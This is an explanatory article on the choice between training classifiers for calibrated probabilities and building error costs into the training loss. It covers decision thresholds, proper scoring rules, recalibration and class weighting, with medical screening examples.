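# Training calibrated probabilities versus building error costs into the training loss

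## What are the two ways of telling a model that some errors cost more?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as e-mails into spam and ordinary mail, or chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that don't. Engineers collect past cases whose answers they already know. In training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit those answers well. The trained program is called a model.

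A model that sorts cases into two categories can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a false alarm, such as a pneumonia reading for a patient with healthy lungs, and a false negative is a missed case. The two seldom do equal harm. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary course of antibiotics, while untreated pneumonia can kill. Somebody has to judge how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and more X-rays can't settle that because it depends on what people value.

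Engineers can account for unequal error costs at two points. With costs at decision time, they train the model to output accurate probabilities and apply the costs only when someone has to act on a probability. With costs in training, they build the costs into the training itself, so that the finished model already leans toward the less harmful error. The disagreement over which is better dates back at least to 2001, when Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* recommended training on the data as they are and then computing the best decision from the model's probabilities. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes costs in training as frequent practice for models that assist high-stakes decisions.

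### A model that reads chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The staff either treat each patient or don't, and the hospital judges a missed case to be 9 times as bad as a false alarm. A cost table records this judgment, with a row for each action and a column for each true state of the patient.

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
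| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Leave untreated | 9 | 0 |

The costs can be in any unit, because multiplying the whole table by ten would not change any decision. Elkan counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money.

Each entry counts only the harm beyond that of the best possible decision for that patient, so the zeros do not mean that treating pneumonia is free. Suppose that treatment costs 1 for every patient and untreated pneumonia costs 10. Leaving a sick patient untreated is still 9 worse than treating them, and treating a healthy patient is still 1 worse than not treating them, so every decision stays the same. Elkan showed that, for making decisions, a table with two actions and two outcomes reduces to a single number, which here is the cost ratio, 9 to 1.

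Adding up costs over many people takes more care. Elkan's example is a table that came with a well-known set of German loan data. The table lists a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing a defaulter. But the lender neither gains nor loses money by refusing an applicant, so the 1 counts a missed profit as if it were a real loss. This mistake doesn't change the decision about any single applicant, but it does distort totals. For two groups of four customers whose true results differ by 8, the table shows a difference of 6.

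### From costs to a decision threshold

Suppose the model puts a patient's probability of pneumonia at *p*. Treating does harm only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost, meaning the average over many patients like this one, is 1 × (1 − *p*). Leaving does harm only if the patient is ill, and its expected cost is 9 × *p*. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

1 × (1 − *p*) < 9 × *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10.

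This 0.10 is the decision threshold, the probability above which one acts. For any pair of error costs,

decision threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

Treating a hundred patients who each have a 15% chance of being ill would mean 85 needless treatments, at a total cost of 85. Leaving them all untreated would mean 15 missed cases, at a total cost of 135. The hospital should therefore treat a patient at 15%, even though that patient is probably healthy. For Elkan, the essence of the subject is that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. His example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

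Suppose the hospital's doctors now argue that the ratio should be closer to 4 to 1 than 9 to 1, because needless antibiotics breed resistant bacteria and a patient whose case is missed usually comes back within a day or two. At 4 to 1, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. For the patient at 15%, the expected cost of treating is still 0.85, but the expected cost of not treating is now 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, so the hospital should leave the patient untreated. The decision changes because the doctors weigh the harms differently, even though the X-ray and the probability are the same.

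The formula also applies when false positives are the worse error. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a false positive is 4 times as costly as a false negative, so the threshold is 0.80. When costs vary from case to case, each case gets its own threshold (*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning*, 2020).

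Doctors reasoned this way long before machine learning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities from the benefits and risks of a treatment and the reliability of a test. The thresholds help a doctor choose between withholding treatment, testing further and treating at once. A ratio of 9 to 1 is also realistic. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a doctor who would do no more than 10 prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer is using a threshold of 10%, which means considering a missed cancer 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The same doctor might use a lower threshold for a father of school-age children and a higher one for an old man who dreads the procedure.

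Experts can disagree a lot about the cost ratio. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help decide how extensive the surgery should be. The usual recommended threshold is 10%, but clinicians from several countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1.

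Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is the share of sick patients the model catches plus the share of healthy patients it clears, minus one. They argue that this still involves a value judgment, because it implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. In the ADNEX validation data, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour, so the method would set the threshold at about 0.49. That treats a missed cancer as roughly as bad as an unneeded operation, a weighting few surgeons would accept.

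### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The derivation assumed that *p* was accurate. If the model outputs 10% for patients of whom 30% are ill, the hospital will compare the wrong expected costs, even if its cost table is correct. The formula needs a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match frequencies. For example, of all the patients to whom the model gives 20%, about 20% turn out to have pneumonia.

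The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, and Silva Filho and colleagues explain it with rain. Over many days with an 80% forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them, so one dry day does not prove the forecast wrong. They reprint a 1920 table that checks 123 forecasts this way. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low.

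Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, note that a model can achieve it trivially by predicting the average rate for everyone. If 3% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, a model that outputs 3% for every X-ray is perfectly calibrated, but no patient crosses the 0.10 threshold and the hospital misses every case. A good model is calibrated and also gives sick patients higher probabilities than healthy ones.

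Some medical software does not output probabilities. Programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis typically give each image a score from 0 to 100. The Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module for screening programmes, warns that a 30 from one product may not mean the same chance of disease as a 30 from another. The formula doesn't work on such scores, so staff have to try out thresholds on people whose true condition they know and count the errors.

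The module uses an example of 15 people, 3 of whom have tuberculosis. At a threshold of 75, the program misses two of them and raises no false alarms. At 50 it misses one and raises one false alarm, and at 35 it misses nobody and raises four. If a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, the errors add up to 18 at a threshold of 75, 10 at 50 and 4 at 35, so 35 is the best choice. If both errors cost the same, the totals are 2, 2 and 4, and 35 is the worst. Whenever the costs change, someone has to redo the count, whereas with calibrated probabilities they only have to redo one division.

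### Where the number 9 sits

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that scores each prediction against what happened. Classifiers commonly use the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% chance of pneumonia. The loss is −ln 0.15, or about 1.90, if the patient has pneumonia, and −ln 0.85, or about 0.16, if not.

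Under costs at decision time, engineers leave this loss unchanged. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, so training pushes the outputs toward accurate probabilities. The training code doesn't refer to the harm of either error. Engineers apply the 9 afterwards, in a rule outside the model: treat if the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 9). The rule may be in a settings file or the hospital's written protocol. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the user guide to the programming library scikit-learn, also separates the statistical problem of predicting probabilities from the decision problem of acting on them, and shows how to set the threshold by hand without retraining the model. The library's default threshold is 0.5, which amounts to a cost ratio of 1 to 1.

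When engineers build error costs into training, they put the 9 in the loss. In PyTorch, another widely used library, they can enter it as pos_weight, which the manual page for *BCEWithLogitsLoss* describes as a weight on positive examples. With the weight at 9, the sick patient at 15% adds about 17.1 to the loss instead of 1.90, while the healthy patient still adds 0.16. This weighting raises the model's outputs, so staff can act at the ordinary cut-off of 0.5. Engineers can get a similar effect by keeping only one in nine of the healthy X-rays in the training data; Elkan supplied the general formula. Either way, the 9 influences every parameter in the finished model, but no single parameter stores it. The most direct way to change the 9 to a 4 is to edit the training script and train again.

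### Legible, revisable and auditable

How well each approach exposes the value judgment about errors is separate from how good its decisions are. The judgment is legible if an outsider can find and read it, revisable if people can change it knowing what the change will require, and auditable if someone can check that the system follows it.

A visible weight in the loss doesn't necessarily show how much an error costs, because the weight may stand for something else. PyTorch's manual introduces the positive weight as a way to trade one kind of error against the other, but its example sets the weight at 3 because the data set has 100 positive and 300 negative examples. That weight makes up for the scarcity of positive examples and has nothing to do with harm. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) did the same in *CheXNet*, an early and prominent pneumonia model. They weighted pneumonia cases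 by the share of negative X-rays in the training set, and the other cases by the share of positive ones. They dropped the weights when they extended the model to 14 diseases, which would have been odd if the weights had stood for harm.

When one case in a hundred is positive, the CheXNet formula gives a ratio of 99 to 1. Autor and colleagues use the same ratio in their experiments and explain that either the danger of missing pneumonia or its rarity in the data could justify it. An outsider who saw a 99 in a training script could not tell which reason was intended.

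Thresholds can be just as ambiguous. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuberculosis screening project in Manila that began with a threshold score of 25 in its X-ray software. Two weeks later the software was sending 37.5% of people for a laboratory test, more than the 35% that the laboratories could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28. After about eight months, having reviewed the data and talked with staff, they raised it to 32. The final threshold therefore reflects laboratory capacity as well as the harm of a missed case.

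The Manila project is a good example of a revisable setting, though. The team changed the threshold twice on the same software and recorded the results. After the second change, the share of people the software sent for testing fell from 32.6% to 24.7%, and the share of everyone screened who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. But users can't always change the threshold themselves. According to another version of the Stop TB Partnership's training module, only the manufacturer can change the threshold score, so programmes have to contact the company.

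A hospital can audit either approach by checking outcomes for patients at the boundary between treating and not treating, if it later learns who was ill. Both actions should have the same expected cost for these patients, so the share who turn out to be ill shows the cost ratio that the decisions actually reflect. If the hospital's ratio is 9 to 1, about one in ten of them should have pneumonia.

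*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a British comparison of two models of heart disease risk. The usual threshold for treatment was a 20% risk over ten years, which implies that missing a case is 4 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. In data on 2 million patients, the two models were almost equally good at telling higher-risk from lower-risk patients. But at the 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model, QRISK2, selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham selected 206. Men to whom NICE Framingham gave a 20% risk in fact had a lower rate of disease. A doctor who applied the official threshold to that model would therefore have been treating a missed case as more than 4 times as bad as a needless treatment, without anyone having decided to do so.

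## How does training for accurate probabilities work, and is it free of cost judgments?

Each X-ray in the hospital's archive is labeled 1 if the patient had pneumonia and 0 if not, with no record of how likely pneumonia was, such as 15%. A model can still learn probabilities from these labels if its loss is a proper scoring rule. These rules, like calibration, come from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues recount that by 1950 researchers wanted a scoring method that would encourage forecasters to report their honest view.

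### Why the true probability scores best

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with illness counted as 1 and health as 0. Suppose a patient's true probability of pneumonia is *p* and the model states *q*. If the patient turns out to be ill, the score is (1 − *q*)², and if not, it is *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

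= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how unpredictable the patient's outcome is. The other term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. For a patient whose true probability is 15%, a prediction of 15% gives an expected score of 0.1275, 10% gives 0.13 and 50% gives 0.25.

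The same holds for log loss. Its expected value is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]. The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at *q* = *p*.

Other reasonable-looking losses fail this test. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, consider the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of its square. For the patient at 15%, the expected loss is 0.255 if the model states 15% but only 0.15 if it states 0%, so training on this loss would push the model toward stating 0%. Buja and colleagues show that the square is the only power of the difference that is proper.

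A loss can also be proper even if other predictions score as well as the true probability. If engineers count errors at a cut-off of 50%, for example, any prediction below 50% has the same expected loss for the patient whose true probability is 15%. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or log loss, only the true probability gives the lowest expected loss.

### Calibration and telling patients apart

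The Brier score reflects both a model's calibration and its ability to tell patients apart. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, set out a formula that Murphy published in a meteorology journal in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed rates. Discrimination measures how far the observed rate in each of the model's groups is from the overall rate, so it is large when the model separates sick patients from healthy ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the disease is.

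Suppose 30 of the hospital's next 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the hospital still treats anyone whose predicted probability is above 10%. The table compares three models. The last two single out the same 100 patients, 20 of whom have pneumonia, but one assigns these patients a probability of 20% and the other assigns them 8%.

| Model's outputs | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Cost of decisions at 9 to 1 |
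|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0291 | 270 |
| 20% for 100 patients, 1.1% for the rest | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0259 | 170 |
| 8% for the same 100, 1.1% for the rest | 0.0014 | 0.0032 | 0.0273 | 270 |

A lower Brier score does not guarantee better decisions at a given threshold. The model that outputs 8% identifies the right patients and has a lower Brier score than the model that outputs 3% for everyone. But none of those patients crosses the threshold, so the hospital would make the same decisions with either model.

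### Recalibration

The model that outputs 8% is easy to repair. Engineers compare its outputs with what happened in cases it did not see in training, then use one of several standard methods to fit a correction that turns 8% into 20%.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, which set its midpoint and steepness. Platt devised it for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a distance from a boundary rather than a probability. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, the curve suits underconfident models, whose outputs are too close to the middle. It can make an overconfident model worse. It also miscalibrates probabilities that are already calibrated if applied to them directly, because no setting of the two numbers leaves every output unchanged.

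Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher output never means a lower risk. The algorithm sorts the held-out patients by the model's output. Wherever a group has a lower rate of illness than the group below it, the algorithm merges the two and gives everyone in them the combined rate. The resulting step function can take almost any rising shape, although with few patients some steps will reflect chance.

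Temperature scaling is common for neural networks and has one adjustable number, the temperature. It converts each probability to log-odds, ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)], divides by the temperature and converts back. A temperature of 2 turns 95% into 81% and 5% into 19%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, a patient whose probability rises from 5% to 19% would now get treatment.

None of these methods can improve how well a model ranks patients. In the example, recalibration can raise a predicted 8% to 20%, but it can't identify which 10 of the other 900 patients are sick. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, the great advantage of recalibration is that engineers need to do it only once. The corrected probabilities then work with any decision threshold.

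A model trained on a proper scoring rule sometimes still needs recalibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of its outputs could lower its expected loss. For instance, if a model gives a group of patients a 20% probability of illness and 30% of them are ill, raising those predictions to 30% would lower the loss. A model needs recalibration when such a correction is still possible after training.

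That can happen even with logistic regression, a simple method that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with a single input and equal numbers of negative and positive cases. The input is spread evenly from −3 to 1 for negative cases and from −1 to 3 for positive ones, so the true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, 50% from −1 to 1, and 100% above 1. A smooth curve can't follow these steps, so logistic regression gives a range of probabilities to cases that all have a true probability of 50%. A model that assigned 50% to every case would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss would be higher because it would not separate the cases at all. Błasiok and colleagues use this example to dispute the scikit-learn user guide, which claimed that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimises log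 loss.

Neural networks also vary in how well calibrated they are. Small early networks were well calibrated, the image classifiers of about 2017 were not, and newer image and language models often are. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference. The poorly calibrated classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss poorly predicted their loss on new cases. With very large training sets, the two losses are nearly equal, and large networks are flexible enough for training to make simple corrections to their outputs.

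### The costs inside a proper scoring rule

The Brier score and log loss both contain a set of error costs, although neither has an explicit term for the harm of an error. Both are proper scoring rules, and every proper scoring rule for two outcomes is a weighted mixture of decision costs over all possible thresholds. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved an early version of this result in 1966, Savage gave another in 1971, and Schervish proved the most general form in 1989. Buja and colleagues worked out what it means for training classifiers.

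To see how this works, imagine a crowd of doctors who all use the same model but weigh errors differently. Each has a threshold *t* and treats a patient if the stated probability *q* is above it. For a doctor with threshold *t*, let a false alarm cost *t* and a missed case 1 − *t*, so that the two costs always add up to 1. At a threshold of 0.10 they are 0.1 and 0.9, which is the familiar 9 to 1. Write *C*(*q*, *t*) for the cost that this doctor incurs with a given patient. Then any proper scoring rule, apart from constants that don't affect training, has the form

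loss(*q*) = ∫₀¹ *C*(*q*, *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*,

where *w*(*t*) is never negative and gives the weight on the doctors at threshold *t*. Different proper scoring rules are just different choices of *w*. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, accordingly treat the single-threshold costs as the primitives from which all the others are built.

The Brier score has the same weight, 2, at every threshold. If the patient is ill, the doctors who make a mistake are those with thresholds above *q*, and their costs add up to

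∫ from *q* to 1 of 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *q*)².

If the patient is healthy, the mistake lies with the doctors whose thresholds are below *q*, and the sum is

∫ from 0 to *q* of 2*t* d*t* = *q*².

These are the two halves of the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives this derivation and leaves log loss as an exercise. The weight that produces log loss is 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)]. For an ill patient, the factor 1 − *t* cancels, which leaves the integral of 1/*t* from *q* to 1, or −ln *q*. For a healthy patient, the same steps give −ln(1 − *q*).

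Log loss gives a weight of 4 to decisions with a threshold of 0.50, about 11 at 0.10 and about 101 at 0.01. Doctors who think a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm have a threshold of 0.01, so they count about 25 times as much as doctors who think the two are equally bad, as do doctors at the other extreme, with a threshold of 0.99. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirms numerically that log loss adds up decision costs with these weights. In one simulation, the gap in log score between a combined forecast and an ideal one was 0.0891 bits per round, and the weighted sum of the extra decision costs gave the same figure.

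Neither set of weights matches the costs of errors in a real hospital. Half of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 0.50, which make sense only for someone who thinks a needless treatment is worse than a missed pneumonia. Only 35% of its weight is between 5% and 40%, the range of thresholds that clinicians named for ovarian tumours. Even then, the Brier score weights thresholds equally only under the convention that the two costs add up to 1. If every doctor's false alarm had a cost of 1 instead, the weight would be 2*t*, which rises with the threshold *t*.

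The choice between the Brier score and log loss can change which forecaster looks better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its average log loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. Average log loss becomes infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to even one outcome that then happens. The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that log loss implies that calling a very improbable event impossible is "an unforgivable sin", a value judgment he thought unacceptable.

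Sometimes the weights don't change which forecaster scores better. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts led to lower costs than the Korean ones at every threshold, so they score better under any proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the cost at each threshold, which shows whether one forecaster is better for all users or only some.

Judging models only by how well they rank patients still involves cost judgments. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one. Its definition contains no costs, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes a result by the statistician David Hand, who showed that the AUC of a calibrated model is also a mixture of error costs, with an undesirable set of weights. Zhu and colleagues explain that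 these weights depend on how common the disease is and on how the model's outputs are distributed, so they can differ between models.

### Why the weights matter only for an imperfect model

Suppose a patient's true probability is 15% and the model states 8%. A hospital with a threshold of 10% leaves the patient untreated when it should have treated them. A hospital with a threshold of 20% also leaves the patient untreated, but rightly. The model's mistake harms only decisions whose thresholds lie between the stated probability and the true one. In symbols, the extra expected loss is

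∫ |*t* − *p*| *w*(*t*) d*t*, taken between *q* and *p*.

If the model states the true probability for every patient, every doctor can make the best decisions, whatever costs they assign to errors. The excess loss is then zero however the scoring rule weights those costs, so training on the Brier score, log loss or any other strictly proper rule would lead to the same model.

Because real models make mistakes, the weights affect which mistakes training removes first. Under the Brier score, predicting 8% when the true probability is 15% adds 0.0049 to the loss, the same as predicting 43% when the true probability is 50%. Under log loss, the first error adds 0.027 and the second adds 0.010. A model trained on log loss that can't avoid both errors will tend to avoid the first.

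Buja and colleagues illustrate the conflict with artificial data that Hand and Vinciotti designed in 2003. Each case is a point in a square, and the true probability rises with the angle around one corner, so the lines of equal probability fan out from that corner. Logistic regression can produce only parallel lines, so it is misspecified, meaning it can't represent the true probabilities however much data it is trained on. It can match the 30% line or the 50% line, but not both. When trained on 4,000 points with log loss, it produced a 30% line almost parallel to the true 50% line. When Buja and colleagues used a proper loss with most of its weight near 30%, the model's 30% line came close to the true 30% line.

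### Proper losses tailored to likely thresholds

That experiment suggests a design between the two main approaches. Engineers choose a weight *w*(*t*) that is high at the thresholds people are likely to use and low, but not zero, elsewhere. The loss stays strictly proper, so its target for a patient with a 15% risk is still 15%, whereas weighted training would raise the output. With this tailored proper loss, error costs only guide where training emphasizes accuracy, and the hospital still applies its own threshold afterwards.

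Buja and colleagues build such losses from the Beta family of weights,

*w*(*t*) = *t*^(*α* − 1) (1 − *t*)^(*β* − 1).

Setting *α* and *β* to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. For positive values, the weight centres on *α*/(*α* + *β*) and narrows as both numbers grow. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the family for AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and output a probability of success. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 4, more of the weight falls on low thresholds. This emphasises cases where an agent was confident and then failed, because overconfidence can delay a handover to a person.

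*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that a loss with all its weight on the range of thresholds in use, say 5% to 40%, is proper but not strictly proper. A patient with a true probability of 70% could then get a prediction of 45% or 99% at the same expected loss. This would not affect decisions made at a threshold of 10%, but the output would no longer be a usable probability for anyone with a threshold of 60%.

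Tests on real data show that tailoring the loss to a decision threshold helps, mostly when the model is rigid. Buja and colleagues split the diabetes records of 724 people at random into training and test sets 400 times. On half of the splits they fitted ordinary logistic regression, and on the other half they fitted the same kind of model with a loss weighted toward high thresholds. The tailored model had significantly lower costs at a threshold of 0.95, where a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed case. The gain at 0.90 was borderline, and at 0.50 the tailored model did slightly worse.

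Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, found something similar in speaker recognition, where a program judges whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. They recalibrated the program's scores using a correction with two adjustable numbers, which they fitted to about 120 million scores and tested on about 80 million new trials. The test counted costs only at high thresholds, for uses in which false alarms must be rare. Losses that stressed high thresholds led to lower costs there than log loss did, but to worse calibration at low thresholds. They also tried isotonic regression, fitted to the same development data, and it did about as well as the best of the tailored losses. It is flexible enough to be right at all thresholds, so it had little to gain from a tailored loss. This fits the expectation of Buja and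 colleagues that tailoring would help rigid models more than flexible ones.

Tailoring also makes training harder. Logistic regression with log loss is a convex problem, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a low point that isn't the lowest. Buja and colleagues show that the problem is not convex with most losses in the Beta family, including the Brier score. Brümmer and Doddington add that the broad weighting of log loss helps keep complex models from fitting chance patterns, a risk that a loss with narrower weighting may increase.

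#### Weights for choosing among models

A hospital can leave training unchanged and use tailored weights only to choose among finished models. Zhu and colleagues propose a weighted Brier score for this purpose. Their main example concerns men with prostate cancer under regular surveillance, who may want to skip a biopsy if their risk of high-grade cancer is low. They suppose that doctors consider a missed cancer about 7 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which gives a risk threshold of 1/8. Because patients differ, the score spreads its weight over thresholds around 1/8 instead of putting it all on 1/8.

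They compared two models on data from 1,612 patients, half of them for training and half for validation. One model learned from the real biopsy results. The other learned from results with simulated errors, so it overestimated patients' risk, but it also had an extra simulated predictor, so it ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.76. The ordinary Brier scores, 0.078 for the overestimating model and 0.076 for the other, were too close to show which was better. The better-calibrated model did clearly better on the weighted score, with 0.088 against 0.096. A narrower spread of weights around 1/8 led to the same conclusion, which suggests that doctors need to agree only roughly on the costs.

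#### Several groups of users

When a model serves several groups with different thresholds, nobody may know how much each group will use it. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, shows how to choose the loss's weights in this case. Each group has a curve showing how its thresholds are distributed. Sharma sets the weight at each threshold to the highest curve's value divided by a constant, or to a fixed floor if the floor is larger. The floor keeps the loss strictly proper. The constant makes the total weight equal a fixed budget. Without that budget, one could improve the stated guarantee just by scaling the whole loss.

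Suppose one group has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 0.50 and another from 0.75 to 1. With a floor of 1 and a total weight of 2, the method gives a weight of 1.75 over the first group's range, 3.5 over the second's and 1 in the gap between them. The second range gets more weight because it is half as wide, so its thresholds are closer together.

The guarantee limits regret, which is how much more the decisions cost than the best possible ones. Sharma proves that the regret of the worst-off group is at most a certain multiple of the model's excess training loss, and that these weights make the multiple as small as the budget allows. For three overlapping groups with mostly low, middling and high thresholds, the multiple was 1.22 with these weights, compared with 1.75 for the Brier score and 1.60 for weights based on the average of the groups' curves.

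Better guarantees did not reliably produce better models. Sharma trained logistic regression on simulated data in two settings, each with 1,500 training cases, 12,000 test cases and 20 repetitions. In one setting, the true probabilities had the form that logistic regression assumes. In the other, Sharma added curves and an interaction that the model can't represent. The table gives the average regret of the worst-off group, in thousandths.

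| Training loss | Model of the correct form | Misspecified model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Average of the groups' curves | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Sharma's weights | 0.30 | 16.98 |

Log loss did best when the model had the correct form, though the differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions. With the misspecified model, Sharma's weights cut regret by about 4% compared with log loss, but the plain Brier score did just as well. Regret was more than 50 times as high with the misspecified model under every loss, so in these simulations a model of the correct form would have reduced regret far more than any choice of weights.

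The guarantee also requires thresholds that are spread out. Sharma proves that no bounded weight can give the same kind of guarantee for a hospital that always acts at exactly 10%. If a patient's true probability is 10.1% and the model predicts 9.9%, the hospital makes the wrong decision even though the excess training loss is tiny. Halving both distances from 10% halves the cost of that decision but cuts the excess training loss to about a quarter, so no fixed multiple of the excess loss can cover the cost of every such mistake.

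## What happens to a model's outputs when error costs enter its training?

Most methods of building error costs into training, unlike tailored proper losses, move the model's target away from the true probability. With some of these methods, anyone who knows the cost ratio can still recover the probability from the output. Others reduce the output to a decision, from which the probability can't be recovered.

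### Weighting and resampling

The simplest method multiplies the loss on every pneumonia case by 9, as PyTorch's positive weight does. If the training algorithm doesn't accept weights, engineers can change the data instead, and Elkan's theorem tells them by how much. Suppose a training method yields decisions at a cut-off of *p*₀, but the error costs call for a threshold of *p*\*. Engineers should multiply the number of negative examples by

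[*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)] × [(1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀].

The hospital's threshold is 0.10 and the usual cut-off is 0.5, so the factor is 1/9. The hospital keeps every pneumonia X-ray and one in nine of the healthy ones.

Undersampling, or deleting examples, wastes data. Oversampling, such as putting nine copies of each pneumonia X-ray in the training set, may make the model fit the repeated cases too closely. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe a method called costing that avoids both problems. The algorithm considers each training example once and keeps it with a probability proportional to the cost of getting it wrong. It repeats this with fresh random draws and combines the resulting models, so most of the healthy X-rays end up in at least one model's training data.

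The best-known form of oversampling is SMOTE, introduced in 2002, which creates artificial positive cases. It takes a real positive case and one of its nearest positive neighbours, then places a new case at a random point on the line between them. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) count more than 34,000 works that cite SMOTE.

Resampling to make up for rare positive cases affects a model's outputs in the same way as weighting errors by their harm, because class frequencies and costs are interchangeable, as Ling and Sheng note. If 10% of patients are ill and engineers balance the data so that half are, they in effect give each ill patient 9 times the weight of a healthy one. Studies of class balancing in medicine therefore also test what cost weights do.

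### How far a weight of 9 moves the output

As before, let *p* be a patient's true probability of pneumonia and *q* the model's output. With a weight of 9 on pneumonia, the expected log loss is

−9*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 9*p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives

*q* = 9*p* / (9*p* + 1 − *p*).

The same formula applies to resampling, as counting patients shows. Of 1,000 patients who each have a 10% risk, about 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. If engineers keep one in nine of the healthy patients, 100 remain, so half of the patients in the training data are ill. A model that learns correctly from these data will output 50%. For 1,000 patients at 2% risk, the same resampling leaves 20 ill and about 109 healthy patients, so the output is about 16%.

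| True probability | Output with a weight of 9 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The weight multiplies every patient's predicted odds of pneumonia by 9, which adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds. The order of the patients stays the same, and a cut-off of 0.5 selects exactly those whose true probability is above 10%. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) proves that the formula holds for any differentiable, strictly proper loss, so weighting the Brier score has the same effect as weighting log loss.

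### Undoing the weight, and misreading it

Dividing the odds by 9 recovers the probability:

*p* = *q* / [*q* + 9(1 − *q*)].

In principle, a hospital that has a record of the weight loses nothing. If its doctors decide that 4 to 1 is the better ratio, their new threshold is a true probability of 0.20, which corresponds to an output of 0.69. They can keep the model and move the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.69.

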